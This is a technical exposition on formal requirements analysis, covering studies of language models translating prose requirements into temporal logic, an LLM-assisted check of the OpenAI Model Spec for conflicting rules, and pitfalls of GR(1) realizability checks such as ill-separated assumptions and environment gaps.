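The checks described so far start from formulas, but most requirements exist only as prose. FRET's restricted English helps engineers who are writing new requirements, but not those who already have a finished document. Language models can translate unrestricted prose into temporal logic, and several studies from 2026 measured how well they do it.

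A translator has to choose the variables, such as "request" and "granted", and a formula that connects them. For a realizability check, the translator also has to decide which variables are inputs and which sentences are assumptions. A mistake in any of these choices can create a conflict that is not in the original rules or hide one that is.

### False conflicts and hidden conflicts

Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, present a tool in which a small language model translates requirements into LTL and a satisfiability checker tests the result. One of their examples has three sentences:

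1. Every request must be granted.
2. Requests will not be granted.
3. Some request will be made.

The tool translated them as

□(request → ◇granted) ∧ □¬granted ∧ ◇request

and the checker correctly found a contradiction. The third formula requires a request at some step, the first then requires a grant at that step or later, and the second forbids all grants. The contradiction depends on all three sentences, because the first two are compatible if nobody makes a request. A realizability check would reject the first two by themselves if requests are inputs.

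The researchers then reworded the second sentence in five ways that keep its meaning. The table shows the results for the configuration that had translated single requirements most accurately.

| Second sentence | Translation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "requests will not be granted", "requests are not granted" | correct | contradictory |
| "no request shall be granted", "requests shall not be granted" | □¬request instead of □¬granted | contradictory, for the wrong reason |
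| "requests are never granted", "requests will never be granted" | three correct formulas, joined by "or" instead of "and" | consistent |

The formula □¬request means that nobody ever makes a request, which contradicts ◇request. A minimal unsatisfiable core would therefore contain only the second and third sentences. In English, those two sentences are compatible, since someone can make a request and never receive a grant. In a document without the first sentence, the same mistranslation would have created a false conflict.

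In the last row, the "or" hides a real conflict because a trace needs to satisfy only one of the three formulas. Having an ordinary program join the formulas would easily prevent this mistake.

Andresel and colleagues conclude that satisfiability checking also helps find translation errors. This works when the error creates a conflict, because an engineer who inspects the core can trace it to the wrong formula. If the error instead hides a conflict, the check passes and the engineer has no reason to look for a mistake. Andresel and colleagues' tool also sends conflicts back to the language model, which tries to resolve them. This could make the translation worse, since the model might remove a real contradiction by changing a correct formula.

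A wrong formula can hide a conflict even when it looks reasonable. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) includes a requirement that allows manual override of an automatic mode except under two special conditions, e and h. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini translated it as □((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → ○p), where a means that the automatic mode is active and p that the override is permitted. This loses the exception, because if e is true, the "if" part is false and the formula is true whether or not the system permits the override. If another requirement demanded an override under condition e, a consistency check would not find the conflict.

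Some sentences have no single correct translation. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could apply when both are false or when at least one is. LTLGuard produced a formula for one reading or the other depending on which worked examples it had retrieved for the prompt. An engineer who reads the sentence one way may not notice that the formula expresses the other reading.

### How accurate are the translations?

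Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from seven published requirements documents and had six language models translate each one into a formula five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted logically equivalent versions. The table's last column shows how often two runs on the same requirement produced formulas with the same structure.

| Model | Correct formulas | Requirements with at least one correct formula in five | Agreement between runs |
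|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 93% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 87% | 43% |

This measure counts two equivalent formulas as different if their structure differs, so low agreement does not necessarily mean low accuracy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest agreement and the highest accuracy. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

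A consistency check needs every formula to be right, so it is less reliable than a model's accuracy on single requirements suggests. If errors were independent, a model with 83% accuracy would translate all 15 requirements correctly only about 6% of the time. In practice, the errors were concentrated in certain requirements. Every model always translated two of the 15 correctly, but only 17% of the translations of the override rule were correct. For the requirement that only the user who started a call may talk while others may only listen, 27% were correct, and many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. The most common error overall, made 32 times, was leaving out part of a requirement.

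Results on standard benchmarks can look better than this because the sentences are short. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four such benchmarks in *NeuroSTAR* and found that in one, 76 of the 100 test sentences also appeared in the training data. After they removed sentences with ambiguous timing from two benchmarks, their tool correctly translated 96% of the remaining sentences in one and 100% in the other.

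Two language models, each run at two settings for randomness, translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving law and a benchmark of robot instructions into formulas. The sections of law average 273 words, and the robot instructions average 9. The four formulas for each text were equivalent for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the laws. At most one of several formulas with different meanings can match what the legislature meant, so many of the translations must have been wrong, or the laws themselves unclear.

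### From a whole document to formulas

Before translating anything, a tool has to find the requirements in the document. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, tested a three-stage process on descriptions of three robot systems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro:

- **Extraction:** The researchers had identified 71 requirements by hand. The model missed 28 of them, including conditions meant to prevent endless loops. It also added plausible rules that were not in the text, such as a safe following distance.
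- **Filtering:** The model decided whether the target system could express each requirement, and was right for 63 of the 71.
- **Translation:** Of 72 formal queries, 69 compiled. Only 25 matched the researchers' version exactly, but a second language model judged another 31 to be equivalent, which raised the accuracy from 35% to 78%.

The 78% depends heavily on the judge, which accepted all 25 queries it assessed for one system. The researchers also gave each stage correct inputs, so errors in one stage could not affect the next. Multiplying the success rates for requirements that should reach the end (61%, 94% and 78%) suggests that fewer than half would get through the whole process correctly. This estimate is rough because one requirement can produce several queries.

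The missed requirements matter most for finding conflicts, because a check can't find a conflict involving a requirement that was never translated into a formula. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of translation into a related logic, there are almost no systems that reliably formalize whole collections of written specifications.

### An audit of a dialysis machine

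*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) avoided the extraction problem by starting from a published list of 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements into formulas for the SMT solver Z3, using a fixed list of 85 variables. The solver found that the requirements were consistent and that two were redundant.

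Under one of the redundant requirements, the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the venous line falls below a lower limit. Another requirement keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit at all times, so the alarm can never go off. The second redundant requirement covers what the machine must do when the dialysis fluid's conductivity leaves its permitted range, but under a separate requirement the conductivity must stay within that range.

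People understand "must stay within the range" as a target that the machine may miss, which is why there is a rule for when it does. The formula follows the wording closely but excludes any miss, so the resulting model no longer covers the emergencies that the rules were written for.

Hall and Eiers also used disagreement between translations to find ambiguous requirements. They translated each of the 64 requirements five times and had the solver test whether the formulas were equivalent. For 12 requirements, they were not. For example, one rule sets the air-detection limit to 0.2 mL for blood flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next sets it to 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". If both ranges include 200, the limit at exactly 200 mL/min must be both 0.2 mL and 0.3 mL. A consistency check cannot find this conflict, but a realizability check with the flow as an input can.

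The solver's examples, such as a flow of exactly 200, helped the language model rewrite the 12 requirements until all five translations agreed. The translations can agree even if the new wording is wrong. In the original rule, the anticoagulant pump delivers the drug "at the set rate or set volume", but the rewritten rule has "at exactly the set rate", which drops the volume option. The tool shows the new wording to a human reviewer, who would need to notice this change in how the machine delivers the drug.

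A more basic limitation is that the audit's formulas describe a single moment, so rules about time become conditions on the current state. For example, a rule that the pump stops after returning 400 mL of blood and stays stopped becomes a condition on the current volume and pump status. "Consistent" therefore means only that some combination of values satisfies all 64 formulas at once, and the audit cannot find dead ends caused by timing.

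### Validating a translation

One way to test a formula is to show people traces instead of logic. Saha and colleagues' tool takes several candidate formulas for the same text and computes traces that some of them accept and others reject. Language models, instead of people, then judge whether the text allows each trace, and the tool uses their answers to correct the formulas. For "no request shall be granted", such a trace could contain one request and no grants, which the sentence allows but the formula □¬request rejects.

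The researchers checked the final formulas for 106 of the Virginia laws by hand. For each law, they looked at one of the shortest traces that violated the formula and judged whether it also violated the law. It did in 89 cases (84%). This is an upper bound on the share of correct formulas, because a wrong formula can pass if the chosen trace happens to violate the law. For example, the law on aggressive driving lists several offenses, such as speeding and following too closely, but the tool reduced it to □¬aggressive_driving. Any trace that violates this formula also seems to violate the law, so the test cannot detect that the list is missing.

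Back-translation checks a formalized rule without requiring a person to judge traces. A language model translates the formula back into English, then translates that English into a second formula. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett applied this method to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Depending on the model and the type of law, 45% to 67% of the rules passed on the first attempt.

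Passing is weak evidence of a correct translation. A separate automatic comparison of the English texts found that about 16% of the rules that passed had changed in meaning, though this comparison is itself unreliable. One researcher also judged 25 formulas without knowing the results of the check. The researcher found a minor error in one of the 14 that had passed and in three of the 11 that had failed. Errors were more common among the formulas that failed, as expected, but the sample is too small to show much.

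Back-translation can also miss errors made in the first step. The wrong formula □¬request becomes "nobody ever makes a request" in English, which becomes □¬request again, so it passes. An engineer who read the English sentence next to the original would notice the mistake at once, so the back-translated text may be more useful to a reader than to the solver.

A third method is to introduce faults deliberately. Hall and Eiers changed one dialysis requirement at a time, for example by reversing the rule for disconnecting the patient's blood from fluid that is too cold, and then translated the changed version into a formula. In 63 of 64 cases, the new formula was not equivalent to the original. This shows that the translation responds to changes in the text, but not that the original formula was right. The consistency check found none of the 64 faults, because every altered set of requirements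 was still satisfiable, even when a rule had been reversed.

Each method relies at some point on a person who knows what the rule was supposed to mean. Newcomb and Ochoa asked the models to explain each formula in plain language, and they recommend adding a diagram of its timeline, but they did not test whether either helps engineers spot errors. Saha and colleagues, three of whom are experts in temporal logic, switched to traces because comparing whole formulas with the text of the laws took too long.

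### Written rules for AI models

AI companies also write long specifications in prose, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The companies use these documents, which describe how their language models should behave, in training and evaluation. The documents are full of defaults, permissions and exceptions, which are hard to express in logic. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues therefore left the Model Spec in English and used a language model in place of the solver (*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, 2026).

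Two rules written in ordinary language can be called inconsistent if there is a realistic situation in which both apply and no response satisfies both. If we treat the situation as the input and the response as the output, this kind of inconsistency is closer to unrealizability than to plain contradiction.

Their method has three steps:

1. **Extract the rules.** The researchers divided the document into 405 rules. For each one they recorded when it applies, what it requires, and any examples or exceptions that affect its meaning.
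2. **Group them.** Comparing every pair would take over 80,000 checks, so they sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups. Each group contains only rules with the same level of authority, because the Model Spec already says that a higher level overrides a lower one.
3. **Verify each conflict.** Claude Opus 5 examined each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply and no response satisfies them, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the problem.

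Two reviewers then judged every reported conflict. The table compares the full method with simpler ones that used the same language model.

| Method | Conflicts reported | Validated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Coding agent with the whole document | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Verification of each section's text | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by section, with verification | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
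| Extracted rules, grouped by topic, without verification | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| Full method | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

When the prompt contained the whole document, the model tended to report two passages that seemed to conflict and miss a nearby exception. Checking section by section found only conflicts between rules in the same section. Grouping rules by topic brought together rules from different parts of the document, and the verification step removed most of the false alarms.

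These are the five validated conflicts:

| Situation | One rule | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants comments added to code that has a syntax error, and only the code returned. | Change nothing the user did not ask to change. | Code meant for use should typically run. |
| A local law requires the model to omit information and forbids it to say so. | Obey applicable law. | Tell the user about legally required omissions. |
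| A user wants a fictional monologue in favor of slavery. | State clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. | Help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view. |
| A developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for another program to read. | Follow the instructions without comment. | Point out false premises. |
| A parent describes putting a child at risk and asks to hear that they are not a bad mother. | The model may be polite to avoid worsening concerns about self-image. | Do not flatter the user. |

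Two of these are doubtful under the researchers' own definition. In the first case, the word "typically" allows code that does not run. In the last case, the first rule only permits politeness, so a response that does not flatter the parent breaks neither rule. Both verdicts depend on reading soft wording as strict, the error the researchers hoped to avoid by not translating the rules into logic. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions, but they did not necessarily agree with each one.

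Each report from this method describes a specific situation, so anyone can compare it with the text and judge how convincingly the two rules apply, without relying on the language model's authority. The absence of a report means much less. When a solver finds no contradiction in a set of formulas, there is none in those formulas, but a language model may have missed one. Nobody knows how many conflicts the Model Spec contains, so the share the study found is unknown. The definition also covers only pairs of rules, so it misses conflicts among three rules that are compatible two at a time but not all together.

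The rules have no formal semantics, or exact definition of which responses satisfy them, so no algorithm can search all situations and responses. The method also does not produce a controller. A lack of conflicts would not show that a language model trained on the rules follows them. A model may also handle a conflicting pair sensibly, for instance by translating the sentence about Canberra and leaving the error for the developer to find. Changing the document would then clarify whether OpenAI wants that behavior.

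## When does a "realizable" result mislead?

A specification is realizable if at least one controller meets it, even if that controller is useless or harmful. The faults that allow this come from how the formulas interact, so a tool can check for many of them without any information about the real environment.

### Assumptions that contradict each other

No environment can satisfy assumptions that contradict each other, so A → G is true whatever the controller does. Suppose an engineer assumes that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, □◇a, and a colleague adds □¬a to see how the arbiter behaves on a locked bus. If the colleague forgets to remove □¬a, even an arbiter that gives both grants at every step meets the specification. Negating the guarantees would not change the "realizable" verdict.

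A satisfiability check on the assumptions alone finds this contradiction. A second check, on A ∧ G, finds assumptions that are consistent on their own but contradict the guarantees. If A ∧ G is unsatisfiable, a controller can make A → G true only by making the assumptions false in every run.

Both checks treat inputs and outputs alike, so they can miss assumptions that the environment could keep if the controller cooperated but that the controller can force it to break.

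### Forcing the environment to break an assumption

Assumptions often mention outputs, because devices react to what the controller does. Here are two plausible assumptions about device 1 on the arbiter's bus, with a matching pair for device 2:

- □((r1 ∧ ¬g1) → ○r1): the device keeps its request on until it gets a grant.
- □◇¬r1: the device is without a request infinitely often.

These assumptions make the specification realizable without preventing the permanent lock that made it unrealizable. An arbiter that never gives a grant now satisfies the specification. A device that makes no request needs no grant. A device that does make one has to keep it on forever, which violates the second assumption, so the arbiter is no longer required to grant it.

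*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a similar problem, in which the forklift sometimes stopped and did not move again. The specification assumed that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift stands still. The controller can therefore break any other assumption that needs the reading to change by keeping the forklift still. The researchers found this cause by having the synthesis tool label each of the controller's transitions with the reason for including it.

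In 2010, Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli introduced the term "well-separated" for assumptions that the controller cannot force the environment to break. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool can test for this with an ordinary GR(1) game. The tool keeps the assumptions, drops all the initial and step-by-step guarantees, and replaces the controller's goals with the single goal "false". The controller can never reach that goal, so it can win only by making the environment break an assumption.

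With an empty goal set, the formula for the GR(1) winning region shrinks to

F = μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. Pre(Y) ∪ (¬Aᵢ ∩ Pre(X))

From any state in F, the controller can either leave the environment without a legal move or keep one of the conditions Aᵢ false from some point on. The assumptions are not well-separated if the game can enter F without the environment first breaking an assumption. For the arbiter, let A₁ be the set of states in which device 1 makes no request. The arbiter can withhold the grant while device 1 has to keep its request on, so F contains every state in which device 1 is waiting for a grant, and a single request is enough to enter F.

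Conner and colleagues' tool also reports whether the controller can force a violation from the start, whatever the environment does, or only from some later state. The arbiter is the second, milder case, because the controller can't force a violation if the environment never makes a request. The tool can also reduce the assumptions to a minimal set that causes the problem, here the two assumptions about one device.

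*On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) checked 79 specifications for well-separation and found that a lack of it was a common problem.

For the arbiter, the engineer can replace □◇¬r1 with □(g1 → ○¬r1), which means that the device drops its request one step after a grant. The arbiter cannot force a device to violate this assumption, so the specification becomes unrealizable again, which correctly exposes the permanent lock. Adding □◇a then makes the specification realizable by an arbiter that has to serve both devices.

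### Plain and strict implication

The stricter version of A → G that GR(1) tools commonly use limits the damage from bad assumptions, because it requires the controller to meet its step-by-step guarantees until the environment breaks a step-by-step assumption. With the contradictory assumptions □◇a and □¬a, for instance, the arbiter can no longer give grants while the bus is locked or give two at once, but it still does not have to answer requests. The stricter version also allows the arbiter that never gives a grant, because that arbiter breaks no step-by-step guarantee.

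If the assumptions are well-separated, the two readings lead to the same verdict. A controller that breaks a step-by-step guarantee while the environment has kept its assumptions cannot then force the environment to violate them. The environment can therefore go on to keep all its assumptions, which makes A true and G false, so the controller does not meet A → G.

The reading matters for a repair that Georgescu and colleagues suggest for the arbiter, for the case where a lock has broken their original assumption, □a. One of their replacements is □((g1 ∨ g2) → a), meaning that a grant occurs only when the bus is unlocked. They say that the specification stays realizable with all its guarantees intact. But this assumption is logically equivalent to the lock guarantee, □(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)). A grant on a locked bus breaks both at the same time, so whether the specification counts as realizable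 depends on which violation counts first.

| When the arbiter must obey its step-by-step guarantees at step i | Is a grant on a locked bus excused? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only if all the assumptions hold in the whole run (plain A → G) | yes | realizable |
| If the step-by-step assumptions have held up to and including step i | yes | realizable |
| If the step-by-step assumptions have held at every step before i | no | unrealizable |

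In the first two rows, an arbiter can alternate grants without reading its inputs. If the bus is never locked during a grant, the arbiter meets every guarantee. If the bus is locked during a grant, the assumption fails and the arbiter no longer has to meet the guarantees. The lock rule is still in the specification but has no effect.

The definitions that Georgescu and colleagues print correspond to the last row, and under them the repair fails. At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so the arbiter must obey the lock rule. Obeying it keeps the assumption true, so the arbiter must obey the rule again at step 1, and so on forever. The assumption therefore always holds, and the arbiter must answer every request, which it cannot do if the bus stays locked.

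The formula would restrict the environment if the arbiter chose its outputs first, because it would forbid locking the bus during a grant. In the paper, however, the environment moves first. Georgescu and colleagues also suggest □◇a, which does not have this problem. But their procedure merges the assumptions of all the repairs it finds, and under either of the first two readings, merging these two assumptions would again allow grants on a locked bus.

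### Controllers that let the environment keep its assumptions

A tool can leave the assumptions uncorrected and look for a controller that does not exploit them. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) illustrates this with a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robot and the obstacle can change rows only in the middle column. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The assumption is that the obstacle visits the other two corners infinitely often, so it can't block the middle forever.

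The GR(1) tool slugs produced a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there. The obstacle can never visit that corner again, which violates the assumption about the obstacle, so the robot no longer has to complete its task. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle column instead.

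Majumdar and colleagues require the strategy to be non-conflicting. After any finite sequence of moves that the strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to continue that fulfills all its "infinitely often" assumptions. An engineer can't add this as another LTL guarantee, because LTL describes single traces and this condition concerns what could still happen at each point. The researchers instead add a fourth nested fixed point to the usual three. The worst-case running time remains quadratic in the number of states, but the measured cost is considerable:

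| Maze (columns × rows) | Ordinary synthesis | Non-conflicting synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

The strategies in the middle column are so small because they all block the obstacle. In another version of the experiment, the obstacle can jump over the robot, so blocking is impossible. For the 3 × 20 maze, ordinary synthesis then took 37 seconds and produced 3,926 states, compared with 163 seconds and 6,000 states for the new algorithm. Most of the size difference in the table therefore arises because the blocking strategies don't have to do the task.

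A non-conflicting strategy only has to leave the environment some way to keep its assumptions, and that way may be unrealistic. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, an obstacle has to return to its first corner to recharge before it can go on to the second, and the robot's strategy may prevent this. Similarly, the arbiter with the two assumptions about requests could give grants only in the step right after a lock ends. This is non-conflicting because the environment can always lock and unlock the bus, but if nobody ever locks it, both devices wait forever. Some realizable specifications also have no non-conflicting strategy.

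*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) takes a similar approach. Its "kind" controllers never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where they could. The paper also presents faster ways to detect that assumptions are not well-separated, which helps engineers who would rather correct the specification.

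### Avoiding the situation that a rule is about

A controller can also satisfy a requirement by avoiding the situation in which it applies. FRET's developers saw this with requirements for a lift-plus-cruise aircraft, which takes off and lands on rotors and cruises on wings. As a test, they changed one of 11 requirements so that the aircraft had to fly faster than 30 knots in hover mode, and they removed the requirement that it start in that mode. To their surprise, the specification was realizable. The flight mode is an output, so the controller could avoid the contradictory requirements by never entering hover mode. When they restored the requirement to start in hover mode, the check found a conflict among three requirements.

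*Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, by Pressburger, Katis and colleagues, reports further surprises from a later set of requirements for the same aircraft. These covered landing, when the aircraft slows from 120 knots and passes through two intermediate modes before the rotors carry all its weight. The first version specified when the mode had to change, but not that it had to stay the same otherwise. This version was realizable, but in an example trace the aircraft switched directly from flying on its wings to flying on its rotors at about 120 knots.

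After the researchers corrected this, they added wind of up to 30 knots in either direction. The aircraft can enter the final mode only at a ground speed of at most 20 knots, and ground speed is airspeed plus wind. With a 30-knot tailwind, the ground speed is too high even at zero airspeed, so the researchers expected the specification to be unrealizable. The check returned "realizable" because the specification allowed negative airspeed, meaning the aircraft could fly backwards. When they required the airspeed to be at least zero, the specification became unrealizable. When they then limited the wind to 20 knots, it became realizable again, with a landing within 13 steps.

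The choice of outputs also affects what these verdicts mean. Airspeed is an output, and a requirement limits its change to 10 knots per step. A "realizable" verdict therefore shows that a suitable sequence of speeds exists, but not that the engines can produce it. The switch to hover control was originally an input, which made the specification unrealizable because the environment could leave it unused. The researchers made it an output, but note that either a pilot or an automatic system may operate it. If a pilot does, the verdict depends on the pilot's cooperation.

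The researchers found both the sudden mode change and the backward flight by looking at example traces. They have since added a feature to FRET that prints such a trace after a "realizable" verdict, using the winning region the check has already computed. This takes little extra work, but a trace shows only one of many permitted behaviors, and somebody has to notice if it is wrong.

Engineers can also require the situation to occur, as the landing requirements do by setting a deadline for reaching the final mode. A deadline would be absurd for an emergency mode, which should be available but need never occur. Instead, the mode must stay reachable. Like non-conflictingness, this condition concerns possible futures, so LTL cannot express it.

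A vacuity check would have exposed the contradictory hover rules, because adding "the aircraft hovers at some point" makes the requirements unsatisfiable. In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) extend vacuity checking to whole GR(1) specifications, including their assumptions. They also compute cores that show which elements make another one redundant. They found that vacuities are common in benchmark specifications and that removing redundant elements can make synthesis considerably faster.

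Redundancy can also reveal assumptions that already ensure what the controller is supposed to ensure. In the arbiter example, a device can end its request only after a grant, so the two assumptions about requests already imply that every request gets a grant. A satisfiability check can detect this because the assumptions contradict the negation of the guarantee. It does not detect the fault in the maze, because the obstacle can keep visiting its corners forever while the robot stays away from its own corners.

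Another option is to inspect the finished controller. Conner and colleagues synthesize supervisors that choose a robot's next action after each success or failure. Their auditor checks every state of the synthesized strategy for deadlocks, violations of the protocol between supervisor and robot, and traps, which are states from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. If it finds any of these defects, the supervisor is not deployed.

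One study compared ways to write the requirements about retrying failed actions, using a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated warehouse-style robot and a quadcopter. One formulation relied on a fairness assumption about the outcomes of retries and tracked which actions still had to finish. It produced realizable specifications whose strategies entered cycles with no route to the goal. Only one formulation, which did not track unfinished actions, yielded usable supervisors in all six comparisons. An audit covers only one strategy, so a tool has to repeat the audit whenever it synthesizes a new strategy.

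### Assumptions that the controller does not need

An assumption can be consistent and well-separated but still harmful if the specification is realizable without it. Suppose the arbiter's specification assumes □◇a and also □(¬a → (¬r1 ∧ ¬r2)), meaning that no device makes a request while the bus is locked. The second assumption is unnecessary, because an arbiter that remembers requests can serve them after the lock. But with this assumption, a tool may produce an arbiter that satisfies the specification but ignores any request made during a lock, and so fails when a device makes one. Under plain A → G, a single such request also releases the arbiter from every guarantee.

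Under plain implication, a tool can find unnecessary assumptions with the same single pass that finds an unrealizable core, but it discards an assumption if the specification stays realizable without it. Rafi Shalom and Shahar Maoz presented a method of this kind in 2023. They found that unnecessary assumptions are very common in benchmark specifications, and that removing them automatically usually saves more synthesis time than the removal takes.

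The assumptions that remain can depend on the order in which the tool tries to remove them, and the result may be worse than the original. For the arbiter with □◇a and the two assumptions about each device's requests, a tool that tries □◇a first discards it, because the arbiter that never gives a grant meets the specification without it. If the tool tries the assumptions about requests first, it discards those and keeps □◇a, and the arbiter must then serve both devices. An engineer should therefore check that the assumptions are well-separated before removing any that seem unnecessary.

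## What happens when the environment does something the model left out?

A verdict of "realizable" or "unrealizable" holds for the game an engineer has written down, with its declared inputs and outputs, the values each can take, the length of a time step, and the assumptions. The real bus, car or mine can depart from any of these.

### Which verdicts survive a surprise

Suppose engineers learn that the environment can do more than they assumed, so they replace the assumptions A with weaker ones, A′. Every trace that satisfies A also satisfies A′. Two things follow:

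- A controller that meets A′ → G also meets A → G. If one of its traces satisfies A, that trace satisfies A′ and therefore G.
- So if no controller meets A → G, no controller meets A′ → G.

If the environment can do something the model left out, a specification found to be unrealizable stays unrealizable, but one found to be realizable may become unrealizable. For example, the bus arbiter's specification is realizable if the bus is never locked, but unrealizable if the bus can stay locked forever.

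A model can also allow behavior that never happens. If the real hardware always releases the bus, a working arbiter exists, and the "unrealizable" verdict for the arbiter without assumptions is a false alarm.

| Verdict | The environment does more than the model allows | The environment does less |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealizable | still correct | may be a false alarm |
| Realizable | may be wrong | still correct |

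The table applies when only the behavior of the inputs changes. Widening an input's range has the same effect as weakening an assumption. Adding an input with no assumptions about it does not make an unrealizable specification realizable, because the environment can follow its old counterstrategy and set the new input arbitrarily. Adding an output or widening an output's range can make it realizable. For example, the specification for the tank that takes in up to 3 liters per step and drains up to 2 becomes realizable if the tank can drain up to 3.

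Changing the time step can alter the verdict in either direction. Suppose a lock lasts 15 nanoseconds. If the arbiter reads its inputs every 20 nanoseconds, the lock covers at most one reading, so the assumption that no lock lasts two steps is true. If it reads them every 10 nanoseconds, the lock can cover two readings, and the assumption is false. But at the slower rate the lock can fall between two readings, and the arbiter may then issue a grant while the bus is locked because it never detected the lock.

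### Which gaps a running system can detect

The model may contain a false assumption, give a variable too narrow a range, or have no variable for something that matters. Software can detect some of these gaps more easily than others during operation.

| Gap | Example | Can software detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| False step-by-step assumption | The bus locks, although the specification assumes □a. | Yes, at the step where it happens |
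| False "infinitely often" assumption | The bus stays locked forever, although the specification assumes □◇a. | No |
| Value outside the declared range | 4 liters flow into the tank in one step, although the range ends at 3. | Only if it checks the raw reading |
| No variable | Methane fills a mine whose pump controller measures only water. | Not directly |

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* explains the second row: if an event has not happened yet, the observer may not have waited long enough. An engineer can make the assumption checkable by adding a deadline, such as "the bus is unlocked at least once in every 1,000 steps". The new assumption is a stronger claim about the hardware, and someone has to justify the number.

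Software that converts sensor readings into the model's variables can easily hide values outside the range the model allows. If it caps inflow readings at 3 liters, the controller receives an allowed value while the tank overflows.

A factor the model leaves out can sometimes be detected through the variables it includes. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that carries a cup between tables, under the assumption that the cup can become empty or full only on a table. The model has no variable for spills, but if the cup empties in the robot's grip, the assumption is visibly violated. Methane in the mine doesn't affect a water sensor's readings, so there is no warning.

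### The arbiter after its first lock

Suppose a tool has built the arbiter under the assumption □a, and the bus then locks for one step. All three of these arbiters meet the specification under plain A → G:

- one that alternates grants without reading its inputs, and so gives a grant on the locked bus
- one that never gives another grant after the lock
- one that withholds the grant during the lock and then carries on as before

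Only the last behaves as an engineer would want, but nothing in the specification makes the tool choose it. The first is also the simplest circuit. The second permanently stops serving both devices, even though the arbiter could still meet all its guarantees despite one short lock.

The stricter reading used for GR(1) does not help much. Under the definitions that Georgescu and colleagues give, the arbiter has to withhold the grant when the first lock begins, but from the next step on it is free.

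*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* gives the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a formally correct controller may stop serving any of them.

### Monitors

A monitor is a program that checks the assumptions while the controller runs. To check □a, it reads one input at each step, and to check "no lock lasts two steps", it also stores the previous value. If an assumption fails, the system can switch to a safe mode, call a person or change its controller.

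*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations* (2024) describes Wong and colleagues' earlier method for mobile robots, which combines several of these responses. Before deployment, the method looks for a strategy that tolerates temporary violations. During operation, it relaxes the assumptions to include the new behavior and checks realizability again. If the revised specification is unrealizable, it asks the user for help. For instance, when an obstacle blocks an aisle, the user has to supply the assumption that the obstacle will repeatedly be out of the aisle. The user may not know whether this is true, but can move the obstacle.

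### Controllers that degrade gradually

The simplest protection is to remove unnecessary assumptions before deployment, so that the system no longer relies on the environment to satisfy them. Shalom and Maoz present one method for doing this in *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability*.

Some necessary assumptions can fail briefly without harm. A controller is k-resilient if it meets all its guarantees despite up to k violations of step-by-step assumptions between violation-free periods long enough for it to recover. An arbiter that only has to answer requests eventually can wait out a lock of any finite length, so it is k-resilient for any finite k. The arbiter with a one-step deadline, which assumes that no lock lasts two steps, cannot tolerate even one violation, because a request at the start of a two-step lock misses its deadline whatever the arbiter does.

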